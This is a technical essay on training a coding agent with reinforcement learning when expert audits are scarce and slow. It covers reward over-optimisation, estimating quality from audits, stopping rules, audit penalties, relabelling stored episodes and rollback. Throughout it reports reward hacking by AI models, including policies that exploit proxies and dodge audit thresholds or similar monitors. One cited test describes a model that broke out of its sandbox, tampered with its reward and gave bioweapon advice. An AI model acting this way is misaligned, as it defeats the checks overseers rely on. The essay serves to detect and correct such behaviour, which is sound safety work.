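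For the coding agent, GRAFT would work even with a monitor that misses many exploits, which is the kind the company can build from 200 verdicts a day. But the 50,000 daily training episodes would come from the agent with both adapters active, and that version may cheat freely by design. To find out how the deployed agent will behave, the company would have to generate separate episodes with the forget adapter switched off and send some of those to the experts.

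## Checking the proxy against fresh audits while training runs

The company can't detect when the agent has begun to exploit the proxy from the proxy's average score alone, because exploits raise that average just as real improvement does. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. To catch this, the company has to keep comparing the proxy's scores with new expert verdicts.

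### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is training past the point where a rising proxy score still means better work by the expert's standard. Researchers had often seen it but seldom measured it, because measuring it takes many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxies on those labels. They then trained a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

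The curves had a regular shape. Write KL for the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers, where π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning. The square root of KL, written d, measures how far training has moved the policy. The gain in gold score is then close to

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where log is the natural logarithm and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. This gain peaks at a distance d* = e^(α/β − 1). With x for the distance as a multiple of d*, the share of the peak gain that remains is

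R(d) / R(d*) = x · (1 − log x)

At twice the peak distance, 61% of the gain is left, and at 2.7 times the peak distance, none is left. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Not every gap between the scores leads to a fall. If the proxy's score equals true quality plus independent random error, and both are normally distributed, then the true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

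Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances, half of every proxy gain is real and quality never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy trained on short answers may learn that longer is better and keep rewarding length after answers become bloated. They also warn that their GPT-3 policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

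*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which over-optimisation begins only when more proxy reward lowers true reward. By that definition, the runs of Wang and colleagues barely count as over-optimised. They trained two policies against each of two proxies, three times per combination. After 600 steps, gold reward had dropped by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, but 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward. This share depended more on the policy than on the proxy. It was 41% and 43% for the stronger policy and 61% and 66% for the weaker one, which the researchers think had less real quality to gain. A long plateau like this wastes training time and is harder to spot than a fall in gold reward.

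Averages also don't show what the agent is doing to earn the extra score. Wang and colleagues looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt that the gold models scored alike and the proxy scored very differently. The answers with higher proxy scores tended to have more formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of resources and disclaimers. Removing the formatting from one policy's answers eliminated 35% of the unbacked gain.

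Neither proxy checked facts, and one scored confident detail higher than honest uncertainty. Policies trained against that proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion earned about the same proxy reward as not agreeing, and did not become more common. The company can likewise compare proxy scores across audited attempts at the same task to see what its proxy overrates.

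### What more verdicts and repeated refitting gain

A proxy trained on more verdicts is harder to exploit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. Newer language models seem to need less data, since one of Wang and colleagues' proxies reached about 80% accuracy with 3,000 comparisons.

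Wang and colleagues also found that the unbacked share of the proxy gain fell with more training data, from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. They generated 64 answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, so no policy had learned to exploit the proxy, and the shares could differ under reinforcement learning. If each comparison takes two audits, the company's experts would need 50 days for 5,000 comparisons and more than two years for 80,000. Ranking several attempts at the same task would be quicker.

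The company also refits its proxy as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should gain if α and β stayed the same from round to round. With k rounds that each cover a distance d/k, the total gain is

d · (α − β · log d + β · log k) = k · R(d/k)

Every round would then add as much as the first. Refitting would keep postponing the decline, but it would not reduce the loss from random error, which is part of α.

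Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested refitting over four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at that distance. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

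Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. A mixed sample of old and new comparisons, no larger than one round's data, was only slightly better than the newest round alone, so pooling seems to help mostly by providing more data. The company can easily pool its verdicts, because training on a few thousand transcripts takes few resources compared with the audits.

Refitting was much better at preventing over-optimisation than at reversing it. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they restarted the policy from its original state in each round. When they instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The coding agent trains in this riskier way, continuing from its latest policy while the proxy changes. The largest policy in these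 experiments had only 410 million parameters, so a stronger agent might recover more easily.

### Estimating quality from 200 audits

Suppose the proxy gives the day's 50,000 episodes an average score of 0.80. On the 200 audited episodes it averages 0.81, while the experts average 0.66. The proxy therefore overrates the audited episodes by 0.15. If it overrates the others by as much, the day's true average is

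0.80 − (0.81 − 0.66) = 0.65

The estimate is slightly below the experts' 0.66 because the proxy scored the audited episodes 0.01 higher than the day as a whole, which suggests the sample was slightly better than average.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this method its name and show how to put a confidence interval around the result. It is the corrected estimate from the earlier discussion of audit weights, with the same audit probability for every episode. For n audits and N episodes, its standard error is

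SE = √( s²(proxy − expert) / n + s²(proxy) / N )

where s² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. Suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, the proxy's have 0.20, and the differences between them have 0.25. Then

SE = √( 0.25² / 200 + 0.20² / 50,000 ) = 0.018

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.615 to 0.685. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 audits. The audits alone would have a standard error of 0.021, so using the proxy is worth as much here as another 87 audits.

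That benefit shrinks as the policy learns to exploit the proxy. The numbers above imply a correlation of 0.56 between proxy and expert scores. If it dropped below 0.33, the differences would vary more than the experts' scores do, and the corrected estimate would be noisier than the audits alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the proxy's part of the correction a weight λ:

estimate = 0.66 + λ · (0.80 − 0.81)

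Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and λ = 0 gives an estimate that doesn't use the proxy. The method chooses λ from the data, so its estimate is essentially never worse than either extreme.

The correction is valid only if the proxy has not trained on the verdicts used to correct it. Otherwise the company would underestimate how much the proxy overrates everything else. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call this reuse "double-dipping", and in their test on housing prices it made the confidence intervals too narrow. The company can avoid it and still use every verdict for both purposes by testing the existing proxy on new verdicts before adding them to the training data for the next one.

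A developer who needs a proxy for a new kind of misconduct may have only one batch of verdicts. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a version of prediction-powered inference for this case, using the same verdicts both to train the proxy and to correct it. This gave more precise estimates than setting some of the verdicts aside for training.

The audited episodes must also be a random sample of the episodes the estimate describes. If experts finish easy audits first, the first 120 verdicts from a day are a sample of easy episodes. Song and colleagues found that when whether a label is missing depends on the outcome being measured, every method gives a biased answer, including one that uses only the audits. The company should therefore wait for all 200 verdicts before calculating the estimate.

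### A stopping rule

To check whether quality is falling, the company compares the estimates for two days. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.018, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.018 · √2 = 0.025. The company could pause training when an estimate is more than 0.05, or two standard errors of the difference, below an earlier one. If quality had not changed, a single comparison would cause a false alarm 2.3% of the time. The mix of tasks should stay the same, because harder tasks would also lower the estimate.

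With fewer audits, the rule becomes too insensitive to be useful. Verma mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when it was extended from 36 samples to 500. With 36 audits a day, the company would have to wait for a fall of 0.12.

Comparing each new estimate with the highest so far makes steady quality look like a decline, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually one that came out too high by chance. Wang and colleagues ran simulations with no true decline, and this comparison reported an average loss of 0.09 standard deviations. Averaging over neighbouring measurements reduced the false loss to 0.02. If the company compares three-day averages, two standard errors come to only 0.03, but it needs more days of audits before it can act.

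A plateau needs a different test, since quality doesn't fall. The company can decide in advance how much improvement would justify another week of training, say 0.03, and stop if the data rule out a gain that large. The difference between weekly averages has a standard error of 0.009, so an observed gain of 0.01 or less would be more than two standard errors below 0.03, and the company would stop.

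### What the five-day delay does to the rule

Each estimate the company calculates describes the policy as it was five days earlier. How much this delay matters depends on how quickly quality falls, which can be roughly estimated from the curve from Gao and colleagues. They found that without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so x is also roughly the current step divided by the peak step. Suppose training raised quality from 0.40 to a peak of 0.65. A fall of 0.05 is then a fifth of the gain, and the curve reaches it at 1.7 times the peak step.

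| Quality peaks at step | Fall reaches 0.05 at step | Verdicts arrive at step | Gain left if verdicts were instant | Gain left with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 850 | 1,350 | 80% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 2,200 | 80% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 3,400 | 3,900 | 80% | 65% |

If quality peaks early, it will have fallen almost back to its original level by the time the company learns that it should stop training. A late peak leaves more time. The curve describes a proxy that never changes, so refitting the proxy regularly should slow the decline. A KL penalty also helps, but it limits progress as well as damage. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but gold reward at a given distance was the same with or without it. A new exploit, however, can spread faster than quality declines on any of these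 curves.

More audits would let the company detect a smaller fall, but the verdicts would still be five days old. The company might try to update the estimate by subtracting the old gap from the proxy's new average. Suppose that average has risen from 0.80 to 0.86 since the audited day. Subtracting the old gap of 0.15 gives 0.71, up from 0.65. But if the gap has meanwhile grown to 0.25, true quality has fallen to 0.61. Over-optimisation makes the gap grow, so this shortcut overestimates quality when the company most needs to detect a fall.

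Extending the trend is safer but imprecise. If the company fits a straight line to the last five daily estimates and extends it five days to the present, the standard error rises from 0.018 to 0.040, even if the trend is straight. The company could also train for five days and then wait five days for the verdicts. This halves the speed of training, but it lets the company see how quality changed over all five days before starting the next five.

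### A warning that doesn't need experts

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal for when to stop training that developers can calculate immediately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with one of two AI graders. A panel of three stronger models also checked Qwen's answers during training, but its judgments never affected the reward. The weaker grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the stronger grader agreed on 92% of both.

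With the weaker grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the grader's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

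The stopping signal comes from the policy's own probabilities. The researchers put the grading criteria into the prompt, let the policy write ten answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without seeing the criteria:

gap = average per token of [ log π(answer | task) − log π(answer | task, criteria) ]

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the answers the policy writes without seeing the criteria become more like those it would write with them. In all four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weaker grader's score was still rising at or near the end of training.

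The company could calculate this gap daily for tasks with written criteria and use it to decide when to pause and wait for verdicts. The evidence comes from one training run per setting. The gap also depends on what the policy does when it sees the criteria, so it can't reveal faults that the criteria omit.

### Audits that change the reward

So far the audits have only measured quality, but they can also correct the reward directly. Wang and colleagues tested this with one policy and one proxy. With probability p, an audit replaced the proxy's score for an answer with the gold score and subtracted a fine:

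reward = gold − F · max(0, proxy − gold − τ)

The tolerance τ was high enough that 90% of the original policy's answers would not be fined. The researchers kept p · F at 1, so rarer audits carried proportionally larger fines. Because gold scores now influenced training, the researchers measured success with two AI judges from a different model family. The judges compared the final policy's answers with the original policy's on 300 prompts.

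| Audits | Share of answers audited | F | Final policy's win rate | Unbacked share of proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |

Training on gold scores alone gave a win rate of 75.7%. Across the three random settings with fines, each tenfold increase in audits raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came as audits rose from 2% to 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the rare fines, which lets a few heavily fined answers dominate each update. Two common alternatives to audits gave lower win rates than doing nothing, 60.4% for a length penalty and 61.4% for using the lower of two proxies' scores.

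The targeted audits checked any answer that the proxy scored much higher than a second proxy did. Per audit, they raised the win rate about as much as randomly auditing 5% of answers did, but the number of audits was harder to control. The researchers had set the threshold to audit 5% of answers, but the two proxies disagreed more as the policy changed, and the rate rose to 8.2%. Gold reward ended no higher than without audits, so the unbacked share was smaller only because the proxy gain was smaller.

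The policy can also learn to produce answers that score just below a fixed audit threshold. Tax researchers look for similar behavior by counting how many people report incomes just under a limit, and Wang and colleagues did the same with the disagreement scores. Just below the threshold, they found 3.7% more answers than a smooth curve predicted, compared with 0.1% under random audits. This is weak evidence, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points. Any avoidance was also small, since the overall audit rate went up.

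All of these audits were instant scores from reward models, so the study doesn't test delay. A gold model may also make different mistakes from a human expert. The study's lowest audit rate was five times the coding agent's 0.4%, and even at that higher rate the audits barely improved the win rate.

### Checks that stay out of the reward

The table also shows that a measure becomes weaker evidence once it affects the reward. With 2% audits, the unbacked share fell from 41% to 20%, but the independent judges preferred the policy's answers hardly more often than without audits. The training had used the gold scores to calculate the fines, so it could lower the unbacked share without improving the answers much. A developer with only the gold scores would have overestimated the improvement.

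Expert verdicts affect the coding agent's reward indirectly, through the proxy. Auditing a fresh random sample of the agent's work still gives an unbiased estimate of how the experts would score all of it. But if the experts all miss the same kind of flaw, training steers the agent towards work with that flaw, and the experts' scores rise along with the proxy's.

Different experts may still miss a decline in quality if they use the same checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a policy trained with the stronger grader to the original model on medical questions. When a panel of three models judged answers by the grading criteria, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria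 was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The researchers think this imbalance encouraged longer answers with more false claims, but they did not test this by changing the criteria.

The company could therefore set aside 20 of its 200 daily audits in which engineers skip the usual checklist and just decide whether they would accept the code. The proxy would never train on these verdicts, so it would have 10% fewer to learn from. After five days there would be 100 of them, enough to estimate the acceptance rate to within about ten percentage points. If the usual audit scores rise while the acceptance rate falls, the checklist is probably missing problems that lead engineers to reject the code.

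At least one monitor should also stay out of the reward. It should differ from the monitor that supplies the penalty, because the experiments on evasion showed that the agent may learn to evade both if they are similar. For example, a monitor that runs the agent's code on secret tests is less likely to share the weaknesses of one that reads transcripts. The agent must not receive the test results during training, and developers should not keep adjusting the reward until the separate monitor stops raising alarms, because that would effectively make it part of the reward.

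Using audits to choose between checkpoints also makes them less independent. If the company compares 20 equally good checkpoints on 200 audits each, the highest-scoring one will appear about 1.9 standard errors better than it is, or 0.03 with the numbers above. Before relying on that score, the company should audit a new random sample of episodes from the chosen checkpoint.

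## Relabelling stored experience when a verdict arrives

If the company keeps past episodes in a replay buffer, it can replace their rewards and train the policy on them again when a verdict exposes an exploit.

### Correcting one episode or all of them

The company can correct stored rewards by giving each audited episode the reward its verdict implies, or by refitting the proxy on the new verdicts and rescoring everything in the buffer.

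Using the verdicts directly is accurate but covers very little of the buffer. A five-day buffer holds 250,000 episodes, and the experts audit 1,000 of them. In the earlier example of a spreading exploit, the first incriminating verdict probably arrives on day seven, when the episode it concerns is five days old and about to drop out of the buffer. By the end of that day, the buffer contains about 36,000 other exploit episodes with full rewards, and only about 145 of them are awaiting a verdict. Even if the company stops training and waits five more days, the experts' own verdicts will correct only 0.4% of the wrong rewards.

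Almost all of the correction therefore has to come from the refitted proxy, so the proxy's errors carry over into it. With 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the proxy would correct about 29,000 of the exploit episodes, miss 7,200, and wrongly penalise 10,700 of the 214,000 honest ones. The proxy is unlikely to be even this accurate on day seven, when it has been fitted to about one example of the exploit. Two days later it would have about ten.

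When the company rescores the buffer, it should keep the experts' rewards for the audited episodes. It could also give those episodes more weight. Each one represents 250 episodes, so adding 250 times the difference between the verdict and the proxy's score would cancel the proxy's average error, as in the corrected estimates described earlier. But a few audited episodes would then dominate the updates.

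### How PEBBLE relabels its buffer

The standard method for rescoring a whole buffer comes from robotics. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) taught simulated robots to walk and handle objects by asking a teacher which of two short clips of behaviour was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers and trained the robots to maximise the model's score. The teacher was usually a script that compared the clips by their true reward.

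Earlier work trained on-policy because a changing reward model causes fewer problems when the algorithm discards each episode after use. Lee and colleagues wanted to reuse old experience, so they chose soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm. It trains a policy together with a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward from each action.

Rewards stored before the reward model is refitted can distort the critic's value estimates. Suppose the first reward model scores a lunge at 0.9 and the refitted one scores it at 0.1. If half of the stored lunges are labelled 0.9 and half 0.1, the critic learns a value of about 0.5. The policy will then keep lunging if its alternatives are worth 0.4, even though the refitted model scores a lunge at only 0.1.

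PEBBLE avoids this by repeating a fixed sequence:

1. The robot acts for a while (20,000 time steps in the walking tasks, or roughly 20 episodes).
2. The teacher compares a batch of clip pairs, and the answers join all the earlier ones.
3. The reward model trains on the enlarged set.
4. The new reward model rescores every time step in the buffer.
5. The robot resumes acting, with the new model scoring its behaviour, while the critic and policy train on random samples from the whole buffer.

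The fourth step has to come before the fifth, or the critic would keep learning from outdated rewards. Rescoring also makes use of experience unrelated to the task. PEBBLE's robots first explore without a teacher, rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar positions, and the reward model later rescores this exploration as if the robots had been practising the task.

Lee and colleagues tested relabelling by training a four-legged robot to walk with and without it, using 1,400 comparisons and ten runs. Relabelling improved performance substantially, and the initial exploration improved it further.

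In the same paper, a two-legged robot trained with a hand-written reward exploited it by walking on one leg, which earned the maximum score. A separate robot, trained instead on 200 comparisons from a person, learned to use both legs. This shows that feedback can prevent an exploit, but not that relabelling can remove one a robot has already learned.

The teachers in these experiments answered immediately, and the scripted teacher made no mistakes. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reports that, in a later benchmark, PEBBLE and an older on-policy method both did much worse when the simulated teacher's answers were noisier.

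Abdelkareem and colleagues see the computation needed for relabelling as PEBBLE's main limitation. PEBBLE's reward model was tiny, but the company's proxy would be a language model reading long transcripts. If the company refits the proxy daily and rescores five days of episodes each time, the proxy must score 300,000 episodes a day instead of 50,000. Rescoring only the episodes that the algorithm is about to reuse would take less computation and have the same effect on training.

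### What happens when old rewards stay in place

Another experiment tested what happens when wrong rewards remain in the buffer. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, filled a robot's buffer with 50,000 time steps of random behaviour and labelled them all with the lowest possible reward, zero. Normally, the latest reward model later replaces these labels. When the researchers left them at zero throughout training, a simulated walking robot performed worse. They think this is because the error in the labels persisted, whereas relabelling could reduce it over time.

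The original labels were nearly right, since Muslimani and Taylor had checked that the true rewards for random behaviour were close to zero. The coding agent's errors would be much larger, because its exploits were stored with full marks. However, the result comes from only one task. The rest of the buffer also received new scores, so inconsistency between old and new scores may have contributed to the result.

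In a different task, they also labelled the stored behaviour of a fully trained robot as zero, and this time the method failed. The reward model had been partly trained on those false labels, so it was probably poor at correcting them. The company would have a similar problem with any exploit its experts overlooked, because the exploit would get a high score again each time the buffer was rescored.

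Researchers still use PEBBLE's procedure. For instance, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained a controller for the traffic lights at a simulated junction. A small language model served as the teacher, comparing stretches of traffic by how well they balanced flow against emissions. After each reward model update, the system rescored the whole buffer so all stored rewards came from the same model.

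### Value estimates that outlast the old rewards

Relabelling changes the stored rewards immediately, but the critic has already learned from the old ones. Leaving out a term that encourages varied behaviour, the critic in soft actor-critic trains to minimise

(Q(s, a) − r − γ · V(s′))²

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward for taking action a in situation s, r is the stored reward for that step, and s′ is the situation that follows. V(s′) is the value of s′ estimated using a delayed copy of the critic. The discount γ makes later rewards count slightly less and was 0.99 in PEBBLE.

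Suppose a robot has found an exploit that earns 1 point at every step indefinitely. The critic values it at 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Relabelling then cuts the reward to 0, so the correct value is also 0. But the critic's next training target is

0 + 0.99 · 100 = 99

Only the current step's reward has changed, and the estimate for everything after it still reflects the old rewards. If each round of training brings the critic exactly to its target and then updates the copy, the estimate falls by 1% a round, so halving it takes 69 rounds.

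The delay in the copy makes this much slower. In PEBBLE, the copy moves 0.5% of the way toward the current critic at every second training step. By the same calculation, the old value would take about 28,000 steps to halve. This is an extreme case, since most rewards don't continue forever and most refits change them far less. Inflation does no harm if it raises the value of every action equally, because the policy only compares actions, but an exploit raises the value of some actions much more than others.

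The company could avoid the problem by discarding the critic and training a new one on the relabelled buffer before the policy resumes training. Offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recordings, follows this order by design. In the *PrefMoE* (2026) experiments, a reward model rescored every step in the recordings before policy training began.

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses no critic. GRPO, for example, takes each episode's reward, subtracts the average for a group of attempts at the same task, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Relabelling some episodes therefore changes the training signal for the whole group. Suppose a group of eight contains two exploits and two honest successes, which earned 1 each, and four failures, which earned 0. Relabelling changes each exploit's reward to −1.

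| Type of attempt | Number | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 2 | +1 | −1.41 |
| Honest success | 2 | +1 | +1.41 |
| Honest failure | 4 | −1 | 0 |

The company can't recompute these advantages from the exploits alone, so it needs to store whole groups. Even then, the group average reflects how well the old policy did at the task. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* that updating the advantages for the current policy would require generating the whole group again.

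### The policy still has the exploit

Relabelling doesn't change the policy's parameters either. On day seven the agent uses the exploit in about half of its episodes, and it will keep doing so until new updates make the exploit less likely. If each step with the corrected reward lowers the exploit's odds by 1%, the same rate at which they rose, it will take about 700 steps, or another week, to return to one episode in 1,000. A strong penalty or a return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread could shorten this.

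An agent that trains only on fresh episodes has no buffer to relabel, but it can still unlearn the exploit once the proxy recognises it, because on day seven each step produces about 250 new examples to penalise. Old episodes would add little. They would be more useful for an exploit that the agent now uses rarely, since fresh episodes would contain few examples of it. But the current policy is least likely to produce those old episodes, which makes them hard to learn from.

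### The importance ratio

To make old episodes stand in for the current policy's own, an algorithm can weight each one by its importance ratio,

ρ(y) = π_current(y) / π_old(y)

An old episode counts double if the current policy is twice as likely to produce it as the policy that generated it, and half if the current policy is half as likely. With enough episodes, the weighted average over the old episodes matches the average the current policy would give.

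A language model writes an episode one token at a time, so this ratio is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Small changes therefore multiply. If the current policy gives each of 1,000 tokens 0.99 times its old probability on average, the episode's weight is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

If the geometric mean of the per-token ratios were 1.01, the weight over 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000. A few episodes can therefore outweigh all the others, and a coding session may be much longer than 1,000 tokens.

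Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, use the effective sample size to describe this loss. It is the number of fresh episodes that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = n / (1 + Var(ρ))

If the policy hasn't changed, every ratio is 1, the variance is 0, and all n episodes count in full. As the policies diverge, the variance is at least e^KL − 1, where KL is the average of log ρ over the current policy's episodes. Substituting this gives

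effective sample size ≤ n · e^(−KL)

If a single old policy had produced all 250,000 stored episodes, the limits would be as follows.

| KL between current and old policy | Average per token, for 1,000 tokens | Effective number of episodes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 92,000 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 11 |

Ma and colleagues assume, as a rough approximation, that KL grows in proportion to the number of training steps since the model generated an episode. They therefore make an episode's chance of reuse decline exponentially with its age. A 500-step-old episode would keep half of its original priority if the decay constant were about 720 steps.

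In practice, GRPO limits each token's ratio instead of multiplying the ratios together. Yoo and colleagues used limits of 0.8 and 1.28. A token in a relabelled exploit has a negative advantage, so updates make it less likely, but it stops affecting training once its probability falls below 0.8 times what it was under the old policy that wrote it. This keeps updates from stale episodes small, but it doesn't make those episodes representative of the current policy. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that the replayed part of their updates remains biased.

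Loosening the limits can be dangerous when training on the kind of episode the company would want to correct. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that with limits of 0 and 5, models learned well from stale episodes at first, so those episodes still contained useful information. It traced later training collapses to tokens that had a negative advantage and had already become unlikely. The tokens in a relabelled exploit would fit this description once the agent had started to abandon the exploit, so the company should stop replaying such episodes when the current policy has become much less likely to produce them.

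### How old an episode can be

Recent experiments with language models suggest that old episodes can help, but that most methods need them to be much fresher than the company's verdicts allow. Yoo and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems and reused stored answers that had large advantages. In tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a maximum age of 10 training steps worked best, whereas the company's verdicts arrive after 500 steps.

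They also found that old episodes should supplement fresh ones instead of replacing them. Their method kept every fresh answer and added half as many old ones. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 27.8% to 29.4%, although results varied between runs by more than this 1.6-point gain. Drawing the same number of answers from a single pool of old and fresh answers lowered accuracy to 26.9% or less.

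An episode's age also mattered in agentic tasks, which are closer to the coding agent's work. Ma and colleagues trained models to search for information and solve puzzles over several turns. Replay that favoured informative episodes regardless of age consistently made results worse. With the age rule added, replay beat training on fresh episodes alone by 46% on a search task and 367% on the puzzle game Sokoban. These are relative improvements, so the larger one may partly reflect a low starting score.

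Several studies created staleness by making more updates on each batch before generating a new one. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. Yet even with 16 updates, the paper's new check accepted 80% to 95% of tokens as effectively on-policy. The two results are compatible, because a 1,000-token answer would still contain 50 to 200 rejected tokens. *BAPO* (2025) reports that greater staleness also made training less stable and made the variety of a model's answers shrink faster.

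Other algorithms tolerate older data by avoiding the ratio between the current and old policies. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces it with a ratio between a fixed target distribution and the old policy. This new ratio doesn't drift during training. Training remained largely stable with 24 updates per batch, though this was for diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right.

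*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) introduces OAPL, which also trains toward a target. The ideal policy under its objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_old(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward and β controls how far the policy may move from the old one. Relabelling fits easily into this formula. With β = 1, lowering an exploit's reward from 1 to −1 makes its target probability about seven times smaller relative to other answers. But the target also stays close to the old policy. If the company used five-day-old episodes, training would pull the agent back toward its behaviour of five days earlier, which could help remove a recent exploit but would also undo some useful learning.

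*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) compared OAPL with a new objective at lags of 32, 128 and 256 optimisation steps. OAPL became very sensitive to stale data as the lag grew, while the new objective stayed more stable and reached a higher reward. The longest lag tested is about half the company's 500 steps, so some form of replay might eventually work at 500.

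The company can measure how far its own policy has moved instead of relying on step counts from other training runs. It would run a few hundred stored episodes through the current policy and compare the token probabilities with those it saved when the old policy generated them. If the probabilities have barely changed, even a five-day-old episode may be usable.

### Reusing the task instead of the episode

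If the stored episodes are too old, the company can reuse the tasks that produced them. It rescores the buffer with the refitted proxy, selects the tasks where the agent appears to have used the exploit, and has the current policy attempt them again. The new episodes are on-policy, so they don't need an importance ratio, and the refitted proxy can score them immediately. Rerunning 2,000 tasks would take four training steps, or about an hour.

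This is most useful for an exploit that appears only in certain tasks, because an ordinary batch would contain few examples. The company should mix these tasks with others so that the agent doesn't train on an unusual selection for long. It should also have the agent attempt each one several times, because one honest attempt doesn't show that the agent has stopped using the exploit on that task.

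## Returning to an earlier checkpoint after an exploit is found

Relabelling leaves the exploit in the policy until new training makes it rarer. A rollback removes it immediately, along with everything else the agent has learned since the checkpoint.

Suppose an exploit starts at step 1,000, an audit samples it at step 1,100, and the verdict arrives at step 1,600. The company saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and resumes from the one at step 950. It loses

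50 + 100 + 500 = 650 steps

or 6.5 days of training. The agent took 50 of those steps before the exploit appeared, 100 before an audit picked up a case, and 500 while the experts worked on it.

### Rolling back or training on

The company could instead repair the reward and continue from step 1,600. At the rate assumed earlier, 1% a step for both growth and decline, the exploit falls back to its original frequency after 600 steps. On these numbers, continuing is better than going back, because it takes slightly fewer steps than the 650 that would have to be repeated, and the agent keeps its legitimate progress and adds to it.

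The numbers are based on the assumption that a model can unlearn an exploit as easily as it learned it, but over-optimisation was hard to reverse in the experiments with a simulated expert. Learning an exploit may also change other behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments (tasks with their tools and graders) that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The model had not misbehaved to this degree before the training.

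Penalising one trick might not undo such a broad change, but restoring the old parameters would. However, the test used 80 hackable environments, which is far more exposure than one exploit among mostly sound tasks, so it provides little evidence of how much harm a single exploit does.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, gives an example of correcting exploits while training continues. The developers audited episodes throughout training and used the findings to repair environments. A grader also set the reward of every confirmed exploit to zero before the algorithm computed advantages. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of episodes for the whole run, although that figure leaves out any the grader missed. This approach seems reasonable while an exploit is this rare, but the case for returning to an earlier checkpoint is stronger once the exploit has spread.

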